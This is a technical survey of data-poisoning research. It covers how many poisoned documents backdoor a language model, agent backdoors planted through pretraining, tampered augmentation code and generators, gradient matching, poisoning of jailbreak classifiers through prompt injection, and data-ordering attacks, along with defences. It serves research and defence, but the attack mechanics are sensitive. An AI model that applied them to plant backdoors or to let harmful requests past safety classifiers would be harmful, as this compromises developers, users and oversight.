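A poisoned page that survives crawling and filtering is mixed with billions of clean ones. Experiments with simple backdoors suggest that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. A fixed share would make the biggest developers the safest, because the attacker would have to publish more for every larger model. With a fixed number, a larger training set gives no protection and offers the attacker more places to plant the documents. The number depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants, from about 250 documents to make a model produce gibberish to far more than 2,500 to control an agent reliably.

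### Experiments with a fixed share

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. They then turned each model into a chatbot through clean fine-tuning and preference tuning, together called post-training. They tested four attacks separately. Three were meant to make the chatbot respond to a trigger by writing gibberish, repeating its own prompt or complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the chatbot favor one product over another or state a false claim as fact.

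Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, and the gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts. Only the attack on harmful requests failed. Its trigger visibly changed the answers, often into incoherent text, but didn't make them more harmful. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the poison rate for the gibberish attack from 0.1% to 0.01%, it worked about as well, and it was still clearly effective at 0.001%.

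They argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data, because altering 6.5% of Wikipedia just before a snapshot would give the attacker control of nearly 0.3% of the dataset they sampled from. But Wikipedia would probably ban a single attacker long before that person had altered so much of it.

The experiment can't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned or on the total amount of poisoned data. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. In practice, developers train larger models on more data, so the same share would mean more poisoned tokens.

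### 250 documents at every size tested

Souly and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much data and on twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight combinations of model size and data quantity. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

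Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normally without it. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that researchers can measure this behaviour directly after pretraining, while they can usually measure other behaviours, such as writing insecure code, only after further fine-tuning.

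The measure was perplexity, which shows how hard the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ of a text are to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as the roll of a fair 20-sided die. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse at that level.

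The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The last column of the table gives approximate end-of-training values from Anthropic's charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% | Increase in perplexity with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 240 |
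| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model was the least affected, although its poison rate was about 22 times that of the largest. With 500 documents, the increases were similar across the four sizes, at about 355 to 460.

The charts also show when the backdoor formed. The model with 600 million parameters began to produce gibberish after seeing roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on half the usual amount of data, the usual amount or twice as much. The two largest models began after about 100 to 125. The minimum of 250 is approximate, because Souly and colleagues tested no number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, and larger models may need slightly fewer than small ones.

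Zhang and colleagues' results fit this if their poisoning rates are converted into token counts. Their attack worked at a rate of 0.001%, or a million poisoned tokens, but they found no clear effect at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and succeeded with 420,000 (250 documents). The comparison is rough because the documents had different formats and lengths.

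An attacker has to try to post far more than 250 documents for 250 to reach the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that trying to post a comment on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of getting it into the training set, mostly because few pages accept comments. At that rate, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

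### Why clean text doesn't dilute the attack

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the larger amount of clean data. They cite *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to comply with harmful requests, to give slanted answers about a politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt named a certain year.

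Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and slanted answers after five passes through the data, but not for the code backdoor. Among the Gemma 2 models, however, larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this could come from how their developer trained them, or that the smallest Gemma 2 is unusually easy to poison. Their second explanation for the general trend is that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models, which wouldn't help an attacker who wants the model to produce gibberish.

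This can't fully explain the constant number, though. When Souly and colleagues kept the model at 600 million parameters and quadrupled the data, the backdoor still formed after about the same number of poisoned documents. The model was no better at learning, so the extra clean text must have done little to counter the poison.

Clean text never contains the trigger, so it doesn't push back directly. But training on it might still make the model forget a little. Suppose a single weight $w$ links the trigger to gibberish, and each poisoned document moves it a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining distance to 1. Without forgetting, the weight would approach 1 however much clean text there was. If it shrinks to a fraction $f$ of its value between one poisoned document and the next, it settles at

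$$w = \frac{\eta}{1-(1-\eta)f}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $f = 0.99$, that is about 0.50. With $f = 0.98$, which corresponds to roughly twice as much clean text between poisoned documents, it is about 0.34, so the share of poison then matters. The number of poisoned documents needed should be constant as long as forgetting is slow compared with the gaps between them.

Nobody has shown that this holds for the largest models. The training data for the 13-billion-parameter model contained about one poisoned document per billion tokens. In a training run of 11 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be one per 44 billion. Souly and colleagues tested nothing close to that, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold. Later pretraining experiments on harder behaviours used smaller models.

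### Language switching and crowded batches

To check whether the result applied beyond gibberish, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Training from scratch is expensive, so they started with a published, half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar in runs that had used the same number of poisoned examples, although those with lower poison rates had also used far more clean text.

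In a related test, researchers took copies of a model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three had a strong backdoor after four batches, even though the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. Those four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned examples, some 16 times the 250 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish, so the number needed was constant within each experiment but differed between the two.

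Part of the difference may come from how many poisoned examples the researchers put in each batch. When they put in more per batch, the model needed more in total. A model takes one training step per batch, so 1,000 poisoned examples are spread over about ten steps if they make up 10% of each batch of 1,024, but only two if they make up 50%. The researchers suspect that a model must train on poisoned examples in a minimum number of separate steps to learn a backdoor. An attacker on the web would rarely face this problem, because a handful of documents scattered through a huge training set almost never share a batch.

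Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How much it weakened after at least 1,700 more steps depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, though not in a simple way. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger later. Clean training could also make a backdoor harder to find. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. It quickly stopped doing this, but its response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

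### Fine-tuning on much smaller datasets

Souly and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in all three. The success of a backdoor that made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

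For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), with $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{\ln\big(\ln(n/2)\,/\ln(1/\text{ASR})\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}.$$

To keep the success rate at 80% as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only about 17% more poisoned examples. If success depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, the attacker would need 100 times as many. The 0.9 is rounded, and the formula gives lower counts than the experiments did, but the 17% doesn't depend on the 0.9. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well.

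The developer's settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the size of the dataset did. With 1,000 examples, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest, one-sixteenth of that rate. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero.

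*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean data could either strengthen or weaken an attack that taught models to answer "Michael" in German. In a training set of fixed size, the rate of German answers rose and then fell as the share of poisoned examples grew, so replacing some poisoned examples with clean ones could make the attack more effective. When there were too few poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the attack. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400.

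With 500 poisoned examples, the effect weakened once batches averaged fewer than one of them. With 1,500, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples and about one poisoned example in every two batches. So this attack had no single threshold that held at every dataset size. The amount of clean data mattered only when the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum. An average of one poisoned example per batch can't be a general requirement, because the gibberish backdoor formed with far fewer.

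### Harder behaviours

Gibberish is an easy target because any random text will do, and the model doesn't have to understand a request. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried the much harder task of making a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a trigger appeared. They poisoned only the pretraining data and then trained the agent with clean data.

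An attack counted as successful on a prompt if the agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is generous, since an attack with a 2% chance of working on each attempt would count as successful on 48% of prompts. A 2% chance might still satisfy an attacker, because a widely used agent is put in the same situation many times.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens, with a string of rare characters as the trigger. Each row is a single training run.

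| Poisoned documents | Poison rate | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

The average over three runs at the highest rate was 10.5%, which shows how much the results vary. The difference between the first two rows is probably noise. Even ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack needed had only a slight effect. The effect seems real, though, because the agent never gave the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

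The choice of trigger and the wording of the documents mattered much more than the number of documents. Hu and colleagues also used ordinary file paths containing a company's name as the trigger. With 0.1% poison, this attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, and it also worked on paths that weren't in the training data. The poisoned documents in these tests stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as technical notes. When the researchers used imitation chat transcripts instead, the success rate was 3.2%.

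Hu and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, so models with the same poison rate were trained on the same amount of poison. Larger models were easier to poison. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This agrees with the general trend Bowen and colleagues found, but it doesn't show how the number of poisoned documents needed would change if the training data grew with the model.

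### Preferences without a trigger

A trigger separates the poisoned behavior from the rest of what the model learns. Without a trigger, an attacker who wants the model to prefer one carmaker to another has to compete with clean pages that mention both. One might therefore expect the poisoned share of the training data to matter more in this kind of attack.

The experiments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggest otherwise, at least before fine-tuning. The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. Because they varied both the poisoned share and the size of the dataset, some models received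 nearly the same amount of poison at very different rates.

| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Poison rate | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

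Before fine-tuning, models with a similar amount of poison shifted by a similar amount, even though their poisoning rates differed by a factor of ten. This is weaker evidence than Souly and colleagues' experiment, because model size also varied and a larger model might learn faster. Each attack also repeated the same 40 short texts many times, and deduplication might remove those repeats from a real training set. But the result suggests that the count matters for more than triggers and gibberish.

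### When the share does matter

The share matters for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with a growing share of corrupted tokens and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose compared with a clean model's. The relative increase $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law in the poison rate $\varepsilon$:

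$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

A small example shows why clean data protects the model here. Suppose clean text pulls a weight $\theta$ towards 0, with the loss $\theta^2/2$, and poison pulls the same weight towards 1, with the loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$. Training minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\frac{\theta^2}{2} + \varepsilon\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{2},$$

and the minimum is at $\theta = \varepsilon$. The loss on clean text rises by $\varepsilon^2/2$, so a tenth of the share does a hundredth of the damage. The number of poisoned documents doesn't appear at all. At the 0.00016% of the gibberish experiment, the damage would be far too small to measure.

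Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent $a$ is normally 2 when the loss is smooth enough, as it is in this example. In their experiments, the exponents weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They show mathematically that data in which a few rare examples carry much of the information can produce such exponents, but they present the link to real language models as a hypothesis. Because the exponents vary, the same share of poison may do more harm in one model than in another.

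### Whether the effect survives post-training

Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor only on models straight out of pretraining, which users rarely see. For the German backdoor, they ran a small test of clean post-training by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought the rate on Pythia close to zero. But these examples taught the models to answer in English, the exact opposite of the backdoor behavior. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose clean examples that counter it so directly.

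Other results suggest that post-training mostly removes the behaviours it trains against. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training switched off a backdoor for harmful requests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of attack was the only one that did not survive. Ordinary post-training contains no examples that teach a model not to write gibberish after a strange phrase, and the gibberish backdoor survived. Hu and colleagues' attack on agents also survived. With the file-path trigger, its success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

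The carmaker experiments don't fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples weakened the planted preferences, even though those examples don't obviously contradict them. Larger models also lost more of the effect, while Hu and colleagues' attack on agents grew stronger with model size. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest carmaker model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues used the same poison rate but found that planted preferences lasted through fine-tuning and preference tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The carmaker experiments used different fine-tuning data, which may explain the disagreement.

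## Corrupting the augmentation step

Poisoned web pages and example answers have to enter the dataset before they can affect a model, so the developer has a chance to find them there. Augmentation code runs later, usually during training. An attacker who controls that code can leave the stored dataset clean and poison the examples before the model trains on them. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates three such attacks on image classifiers.

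### What augmentation does and who writes it

A picture of a dog still shows a dog after someone flips it, crops it or turns it slightly. Augmentation software makes such changes at random, so the model sees a different version on each pass through the data and learns not to rely on details like the dog's position. This is much cheaper than collecting more photographs. Some routines change the images more:

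- Mixup blends two whole images and their labels. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat gets the label 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area.
- AugMix sends an image through several random chains of simple changes, then blends the results with the original.
- A generator network draws new images, starting from an existing image or from the name of a class.

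A language model can augment text data by paraphrasing existing examples or writing new ones. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers use model-written data at almost every stage of training language models.

Developers often run image augmentation code from open-source libraries without reading it. They also rarely look at its output, partly because there is so much of it. Rance and colleagues trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 300 passes, which can produce 15 million augmented images. These images normally go straight to the model without anyone saving them.

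In the experiments, the attacker controls only the augmentation routine, which receives images and labels but has no access to the model being trained. One attack also needs to change labels, and another needs to store information between batches. Augmentation code can usually do both, because developers often run it as a wrapper around the whole dataset.

### A rotation as the trigger

The simplest attack is a version of *BadNets* that uses an ordinary transform as the trigger instead of a sticker. The augmentation routine rotates a fixed share of the images 45 degrees clockwise, changes their labels to class 0, and leaves the other images unchanged. The classifier learns to assign any image with this rotation to class 0, so the attacker can later set off the backdoor by rotating an image the same way.

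On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model put 100% of tilted test images in class 0. A model without the backdoor put about 10% there, which is the correct share. Clean accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% without the attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. Blurring the image was an equally effective trigger, and inverting its colours worked 99% of the time. Turning the image upside down was less reliable. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it worked 92% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 3 percentage points, probably because many upside-down images are hard to tell from upright ones.

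### A generator that draws the trigger

For their second attack, Rance and colleagues used DAGAN, a generator that takes an image and some random noise and produces another image of the same class. Given a handwritten 1, a normal DAGAN produces a different 1, and the new image keeps the label "1". The researchers trained a DAGAN that, when given a 1, sometimes produced a 0 with a trigger pattern on it. This image also kept the label "1", so the classifier learned to classify a 0 with the trigger as a 1. The backdoor is in the generator's weights, so reading the code will not reveal it.

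The paper calls this a clean-label attack because no code edits the labels. But anyone who looked at the image would see a 0 labelled "1", so the attack doesn't fit the usual meaning of the term.

The attack also noticeably reduced accuracy on clean inputs. When the generator added the trigger to half of its images of 1s, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on MNIST, but clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the version that succeeded every time cut clean accuracy from 84% to 26%. A developer would almost certainly reject such a model. Some of the loss may come from DAGAN itself, since the baseline classifier appears to have used no generator.

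Newer generators avoid this drawback. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion, on a dataset in which every picture of one class carried a trigger. When a developer later uses the model to generate pictures of that class, they contain the trigger. The labels are correct, so this is a clean-label attack.

On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of real and generated images, a faint wave pattern worked as a trigger 99.6% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 94.2%, compared with 94.5% with a clean generator and 93.8% with no generated images, so the developer would still see an improvement. Triggers made of finer detail did worse because generators tend to smooth it away. One such trigger worked 99% of the time when placed directly in training images, but only 63% when it had to pass through the generator.

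Training a large generator from scratch is expensive, so a real attacker would more likely fine-tune a published one and offer it for download. This approach was harder to make work, and plain fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion with a finely detailed trigger had a success rate of 2.5% on ten ImageNet classes. Lu and colleagues raised that to 46.5% by redesigning the trigger and the loss, and the wave pattern reached 64%. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), which describes another attack through a tampered generator, lists medical imaging, surveillance and traffic-sign recognition among the fields where researchers have trained models on generated images.

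### Clean images that act like poisoned ones

In the third attack, every image and every label that comes out of the augmentation routine is one that the honest routine could have produced. It relies on gradient matching, which follows from the way training works. If the model has parameters $\theta$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, one training step on a batch is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g$$

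where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on that batch. In this formula, the images and labels affect the model only through $g$. Two batches with the same gradient have exactly the same effect, even if they look nothing alike.

Let $g_p$ be the gradient of an openly poisoned batch, with triggers and false labels, and let $g_c(w)$ be the gradient of a clean batch that the routine has augmented with settings $w$. Starting from the same model, a step on each batch gives two models that differ by

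$$\lVert \theta_c - \theta_p \rVert = \eta\,\lVert g_c(w) - g_p \rVert.$$

The attacker therefore searches for the settings that make this difference as small as possible:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \lVert g_c(w) - g_p \rVert$$

A toy example shows how clean images can add up to a poisoned gradient. Suppose one weight links a bright corner to the class "aeroplane", and each picture labelled "aeroplane" pushes that weight up in proportion to how bright its corner is. The poisoned batch contains one dog labelled "aeroplane" with a fully bright corner, which pushes the weight up by 1. The clean batch contains 25 real aeroplanes with very slightly brightened corners, and each pushes the weight up by 0.04, so the total is the same even though no single picture looks suspicious.

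An exact match isn't necessary. Let $A(\theta)$ be the loss that measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants. For a small step,

$$A(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx A(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla A(\theta)\cdot g_c.$$

This loss falls whenever $\nabla A$ and $g_c$ point less than 90 degrees apart. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, the step makes 30% as much progress as a step of the same length in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Geiping therefore matched only the direction of the gradients in the clean-label attack described earlier. A small positive cosine can be enough if it stays positive during training. In Geiping's tests, the cosine stayed positive on average throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data.

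Geiping altered the pixels of the training images, while Rance and colleagues changed only AugMix's settings. Their corrupted routine handles each batch in four steps:

1. It makes a private copy of the batch, adds triggers and false labels to it, and computes the gradient.
2. It augments the clean batch with randomly chosen blending weights and computes that gradient too.
3. It adjusts the weights to bring the two gradients closer together, and repeats this 200 times.
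4. It discards the private copy and passes on the clean, augmented images with their correct labels.

The routine has no access to the developer's model, so it trains a substitute model alongside it and computes the gradients on that. The method builds on an earlier attack that changed only the order of the training data. That attack had to try random orders, but AugMix's blending weights vary continuously, so the routine can calculate which direction to adjust them.

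In the tests, the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 for ten clean passes and then on just ten batches from the corrupted routine. AugMix had 21 adjustable numbers per image, so the attacker could adjust more numbers in larger batches.

| Images per batch | Adjustable numbers | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 672 | 84.1% | 79.7% | 84.7% |
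| 64 | 1,344 | 84.0% | 79.5% | 89.9% |
| 128 | 2,688 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 95.8% |

The conditions favoured the attacker. The stand-in was the same type of network as the developer's, which a library author would normally have to guess. The corrupted batches also came last, so there was no later clean training that could have weakened the backdoor. A developer who knew the model should reach 84% might well investigate a drop of nearly 5 points.

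### Text written by a tampered language model

A corrupted language model, like a corrupted image generator, might pass on poison if a developer trains another model on its answers. Liang and colleagues found that this rarely happens with ordinary attacks. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data with 2% poison and had it answer prompts from standard datasets. In nearly every test, fewer than 1% of the answers contained the attacker's content, although most of the attacks worked well on the corrupted model itself.

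The attacker doesn't choose the prompts, and few of them touch on the attacker's topic. In the datasets that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% did. At that rate, even a model that gave a poisoned answer to every relevant prompt would poison only 240 of 100,000 answers, and adding more poison to that model's training data wouldn't raise the number. A share this low can still be unsafe, because some backdoors need only a few hundred examples.

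Liang and colleagues then designed poison to spread by placing the attacker's text inside ordinary answers on other subjects, so the model learned to insert it almost anywhere. With the same 2% of poison, up to 88% of the model's new answers contained the text. Such answers are also easier to notice. A filter that looked for sudden changes in how predictable the text was caught 87% of the crudest poisoned examples but only about 30% of the better disguised ones. It wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples.

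### When a user's report becomes several training examples

Some training pipelines generate variants of text that outsiders submit. Companies use safety classifiers to block harmful requests to their chatbots, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past these safeguards. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed repairing a classifier using only a few examples of a new jailbreak. A language model writes variants of each example, and the developer retrains the classifier on them. In tests, this made jailbreaks much less successful while blocking only a few more harmless requests. The variants helped the classifier recognise the method behind a jailbreak instead of just one wording.

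But multiplying the reports also multiplies their senders' influence. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can only submit jailbreaks, with no control over the labels or the harmless half of the training data. The submission has to work as a jailbreak, or the developer would ignore it. Anyone who can use the chatbot could in principle supply one, because the developer collects jailbreaks it catches users sending.

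Huang and colleagues say Anthropic's safeguards use this framework. Anthropic pays people who report serious jailbreaks, has contractors watch public forums for them, and says it trains its classifiers on synthetic data. These statements don't establish that a stranger's report can enter training without review.

In the experiments, each submission produced about three training examples, so 18 submissions were enough to poison roughly 1% of the 6,000-example training set. The paper's closing statement refers to hundreds of examples from a single input, far more than the experiments produced. An attacker would need proportionally more submissions to reach the same poison rate in a larger training set, but the researchers did not establish whether the attack's success depends on the rate or the number of poisoned examples.

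With 1% poison, the attacker could make the classifier block harmless questions of a chosen kind. The poisoned classifier blocked 98% of questions about professional law in one test and every multiple-choice question in another, while a classifier retrained without poison blocked almost none. The attacker could also plant a backdoor that let harmful requests through. In the most successful case, 96% of general harmful requests passed when they contained the trigger.

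The attack depends on prompt injection, because the model that writes the variants has to follow instructions in the submission. When the researchers replaced that model with one trained to resist such instructions, the share of law questions that the classifier blocked fell from 98% to zero. Screening the submissions with another language model caught about 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues used fixed, handwritten attacks and expect an attacker who adapted to these defences to do better. Before publishing, they notified the companies they thought might be affected.

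### Augmentation as a defence

Uncorrupted augmentation can weaken poisoning. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues added a small square patch to every training image of one CIFAR-10 class. The patch made the model choose that class 100% of the time without strong augmentation, but only 36% of the time with CutMix, because the pasted rectangles often cut the patch apart or covered it. Accuracy on clean images also rose from 85% to 94%, since the model could no longer rely on the patch and had to learn what the class looked like.

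Mixup didn't help in this test. A blended image still contains the whole patch, only fainter, and its label still includes the attacker's class. But when only 10% of the class carried the patch, mixup lowered the attack's success rate from 57% to 42%, and CutMix lowered it to 23%.

The order was different for the clean-label gradient-matching attack. It alters the whole image, so blending weakens the alterations more than cutting does. Borgnia and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew which augmentation the developer used and prepared the poisoned images accordingly.

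| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Success if the attacker prepares for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 92.1% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixup with two images | 91.5% | 45% | 72% |
| Mixup with four images | 87.5% | 5% | 55% |
| CutMix | 91.6% | 75% | 60% |
| Cutout, which blanks out a random patch | 91.6% | 60% | 81% |
| MaxUp, which trains on the hardest of several cutout versions | 86.1% | 5% | 20% |

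The two strongest defences lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 6 points, contrary to the paper's title. Each success rate is an average over only 20 runs, so CutMix's better result against the prepared attacker may be due to chance. Preparation clearly helped the attacker against most of the other defences. Geiping also found that it helped against ordinary flips and crops, which cut the success of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%. Success rose back to 91% when the attacker applied random flips and crops while designing the poison.

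Rewriting training text can weaken poisoning, as mixing images can. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite every fine-tuning example before training. Averaged over five backdoors and four models, paraphrasing cut attack success from 75% to 41%. Showing the rewriting model similar harmless examples cut it to 31%, but made the whole process take 38.5% longer. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that a bias carried in model-written answers often survived paraphrasing, and that its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number.

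All these defences assume that no one has tampered with the augmentation step. If a developer installs a corrupted copy of AugMix to protect the model, the attacker chooses the settings that should be random. A corrupted rewriting model could likewise add poison to every example it was meant to clean.

Running uncorrupted augmentation after the corrupted routine may not help much either. CutMix can cut up a small patch, but every piece of a rotated image is still rotated. The CIFAR-10 models in the rotation attack also trained with random flips and shifts, and the trigger still worked every time. Random rotations with correct labels would probably help more, because they would give the model clean examples that contradict the false ones. In the AugMix attack, later changes to the images would disturb the matched gradients, but an attacker who knew about those changes could allow for them,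 as Geiping did.

Checks on the stored dataset can't find any of these attacks, so Rance and colleagues advise developers to check both the source and the output of augmentation libraries. Comparing labels before and after augmentation would expose the rotation attack, unless the routine, like CutMix, changes labels anyway. Looking at a sample of generated images would expose the mislabelled zeros, though perhaps not a faint wave pattern. The corrupted AugMix passes both checks, but its code trains a second model and recalculates gradients 200 times for each batch. A careful reader could find that code, and it makes training noticeably slower.

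## Corrupting data order, loss code and hyperparameters

The corrupted AugMix routine still had to change images, though only in ways that an uncorrupted copy might have. An attacker can also do harm without touching the dataset, by controlling the order in which a model trains on the data, the code that computes the loss, or the hyperparameters. Experiments have shown that bad ordering can ruin a classifier and that corrupted loss code can plant reliable backdoors. The evidence on hyperparameters is less direct and comes mostly from researchers who wanted to make poisoning harder.

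### Why the order of batches matters

In stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, the software updates the model once per batch and is supposed to draw the batches at random. A single batch may give a misleading gradient, but the average over random batches matches the gradient of the whole training set, so the errors tend to cancel. Developers rarely check that the order is random, according to *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021).

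An example with two batches shows why order matters. Suppose batch A pulls a weight $\theta$ towards 0, with the loss $\theta^2/2$, and batch B pulls it towards 1, with the loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$. The weight starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.25 and then 0.625. Training on B and then A takes it to 0.75 and then 0.375, so the later batch has more influence in both cases.

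For $N$ batches with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$ and learning rate $\eta$, the parameters after one pass are

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1) + \dots$$

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, because it pairs each batch $j$ with the batches $k$ that came before it. The factor $\nabla^2 L_j$ describes how the gradient of batch $j$ changes when the parameters move, and earlier batches have already moved them.

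In the two-batch example, the results of the two orders differ by exactly $\eta^2$, which is 0.25 at a learning rate of 0.5 but only 0.0001 at a rate of 0.01. An attacker can make up for a small difference by arranging many batches so that their effects add up. With 100 copies of each batch and a learning rate of 0.1, alternating between A and B keeps the weight close to 0.5, while training on all the A batches and then all the B batches brings it almost exactly to 1.

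### Slowing and ruining a model

The attack code in these experiments sits between the stored data and the model. It could be in the operating system, the disk, the program that draws random samples, or the code that loads batches in advance. It needs no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the data. During the first pass, it records every example and trains a small stand-in model. From then on, it ranks the examples by the stand-in's loss and uses that ranking to order them, such as from lowest to highest. Examples with a large loss usually have large gradients, so the ranking can substitute for calculating the order-dependent term and takes less computation.

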